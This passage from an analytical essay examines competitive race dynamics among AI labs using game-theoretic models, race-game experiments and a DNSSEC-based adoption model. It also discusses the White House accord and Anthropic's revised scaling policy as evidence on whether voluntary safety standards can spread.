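More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity always makes it safer. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

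The danger can increase when teams know how capable they are. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also learns the other's. This seems to count against standards that ask labs to publish how capable their models are. But Askell and colleagues argue that information about a company's intentions and actions can build trust, so a standard could ask for more detail about precautions than about capabilities.

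Complete openness has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign rivals.

Askell and colleagues caution that the AI race may not have the single finish line and single prize that Armstrong and colleagues assume. Competition could continue indefinitely, and a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first is worth less, companies gain less by cutting corners on safety. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from early sales too, do not abandon safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for sellers.

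### Experiments with a race game

Researchers have begun to test the theory on people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had people and language models play a race between two players representing companies. In each round, a player chooses Safe, which advances them by 1 point, or Unsafe, which advances them by 1.5 but brings a risk of losing everything at the end of the race. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

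*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with people in which players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Both competition and each player's own taste for risk therefore influenced their choices. This fits the worry that a lab will cut corners to catch up.

The game differs from a real race because an unlucky player loses only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could also harm rivals and the public. If people take risks when they bear the whole loss, they may take more when others share it. But a lab's directors have far more to lose than the game's players, which could make them more careful.

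### An adoption model with rivals

Ozment and Schechter's model can take a race into account with one more term. Let s be a lab's private gain from adopting a standard and c the direct cost. Let d be what the lab would lose to its rivals if none of them adopted, and x the share of rivals that do. Adopting then pays if

s > c + d(1 − x)

If s is greater than c, the tipping point is x* = 1 − (s − c)/d, or zero if this is negative. Nobody has measured these quantities for any lab, so the numbers below, which assume s = 1 and c = 0.5, are only illustrative. The last column applies to a lab with four equally important rivals.

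| Loss to rivals, d | Share of rivals that must adopt first | Out of four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | More than 50% | 3 |
| 2 | More than 75% | 4 |
| 4 | More than 87.5% | 4 |

The first row resembles DNSSEC, where a registrar loses little by delaying. With d = 2, a lab would adopt only if all four rivals did, so a single holdout could stop everyone. A penalty for not adopting that adds 0.5 to s would lower the threshold for d = 2 from 75% to 50%, and three rivals would be enough. But if s is less than c, a lab does better by not adopting, even when every rival has adopted, and an agreement to adopt together would not last.

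Anthropic's framework makes commitments with much the same structure. If Anthropic has a clear lead (d close to zero) in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risks are under control, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures (x = 1), Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but does not promise a delay. Between these cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

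The formula leaves out one temptation. A lab may gain most of all by racing ahead while every rival holds back. Askell and colleagues represent this with four payoffs. Suppose that two labs each get 4 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless lab gets 3. Let p be the probability that the other lab is careful. Being careful pays if

4p > 3p + (1 − p), which means p > 0.5.

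This is a stag hunt, so enough trust will solve it. If the lone careless lab gets 5 instead of 3, the condition becomes 4p > 4p + 1, which is never true, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve. DNSSEC is at worst a stag hunt, because a domain owner gains no advantage over others by remaining unsigned. Labs may face the prisoner's dilemma, though Askell and colleagues note that companies that deal with one another repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish betrayal.

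### Few labs, but close rivals

The AI industry's concentration gives some grounds for optimism. The heads of the leading American companies met around one White House table in September, whereas nobody could have assembled the owners of .com's 159 million domains. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had rejected the EU's code, called the meeting's result one "that the whole industry could come to". About nine weeks later, the companies had dates for their first steps.

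A small group can also influence everyone else. In the routing simulation by Chan and colleagues, adoption by the 25 best-connected networks could lead almost all the others to adopt too. If the leading labs treated an audit as normal, their customers might begin to expect one from smaller developers.

Other industries have managed something similar. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects power plants and spreads good practice. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. Its example is encouraging for AI labs only if a regulator also backs their agreement.

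Rivalry between labs is a reason for pessimism. Gan models the time between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if three labs race and 69 months if they share a limit on research. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost. Gan expects the White House accord to leave the speed of the race unchanged, because it doesn't limit any lab's research and each lab still gains as much by going faster.

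Gan's figures are not strong evidence by themselves. Gan took the 18 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and chose the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. No strength of competition makes the model fit a period shorter than about 13 months. The finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule is more useful than the exact numbers, and it agrees with what labs say about themselves.

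In its policy, Anthropic attributes the February 2026 change to "a collective action problem". The earlier version had committed the company to pause under certain conditions, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A lab has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals, but the new policy's conditions do depend on what those rivals do.

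The change may also have made later agreements harder. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Askell and colleagues warn that such distrust can reinforce itself, since a company that expects others to back out has more reason to back out first.

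Both readings may be right, but about different standards. When adopting a standard takes little time, d is small and a few labs can agree quickly. Such standards probably include frameworks, marks and the appointment of auditors. If adoption would delay a lab, d is large, and one holdout can be enough to prevent agreement. The accord fits this pattern, since it does not restrict speed and its signatories agreed in December on dates for hiring auditors but not for finishing an audit. Labs have also kept their frameworks while weakening their promises to pause. If the pattern holds, most of the accord's signatories will soon have auditors, but few will hold back a model because of what an auditor finds.

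The accord also shows the limits of an agreement among a few companies. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft. A competitor abroad can keep d high for American labs even if those labs all trust one another.

### One protocol as a guide

A single protocol such as DNSSEC is a weak basis for prediction. Someone who chose HTTPS instead might expect voluntary standards to spread almost everywhere once they are cheap to adopt and powerful companies insist on them. DNSSEC attracts attention because so few have adopted it, so choosing it as the precedent partly determines the conclusion. The 7% rate of securely signed domains does not predict uptake in AI, where 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework within about 19 months.

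The objection is weaker against the individual causes. Many registries and companies use the same protocol under different conditions, so researchers could compare .nl with .com, or one Dutch company's domains before and after it changed its default. Such comparisons are good evidence that defaults and discounts matter for DNSSEC, but not of how often standards fail in general. There is much less evidence that the same causes apply to AI labs. For standards that depend on judgment, the nuclear and chemical programmes may be better precedents than anything from the internet.

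Low uptake is also not always a mistake. Specialists still disagree about whether DNSSEC is worth its risk, and some owners of unsigned domains may be right not to sign them. A lab may also be right to reject a badly designed test. Comparing adoption rates cannot show which AI standards deserve to spread.

Time may be the most serious limit. Engineers signed the root 13 years after the first specification, and the internet kept working in the meantime. In Gan's baseline, the whole dangerous period lasts 18 months, which is shorter than the delay the custody dispute may have caused. If that estimate is roughly right, most remedies that worked for DNSSEC would be too slow for AI. Norway's registry did get more than half of its domains signed within months, but it had the contract, training and discount ready when it began.
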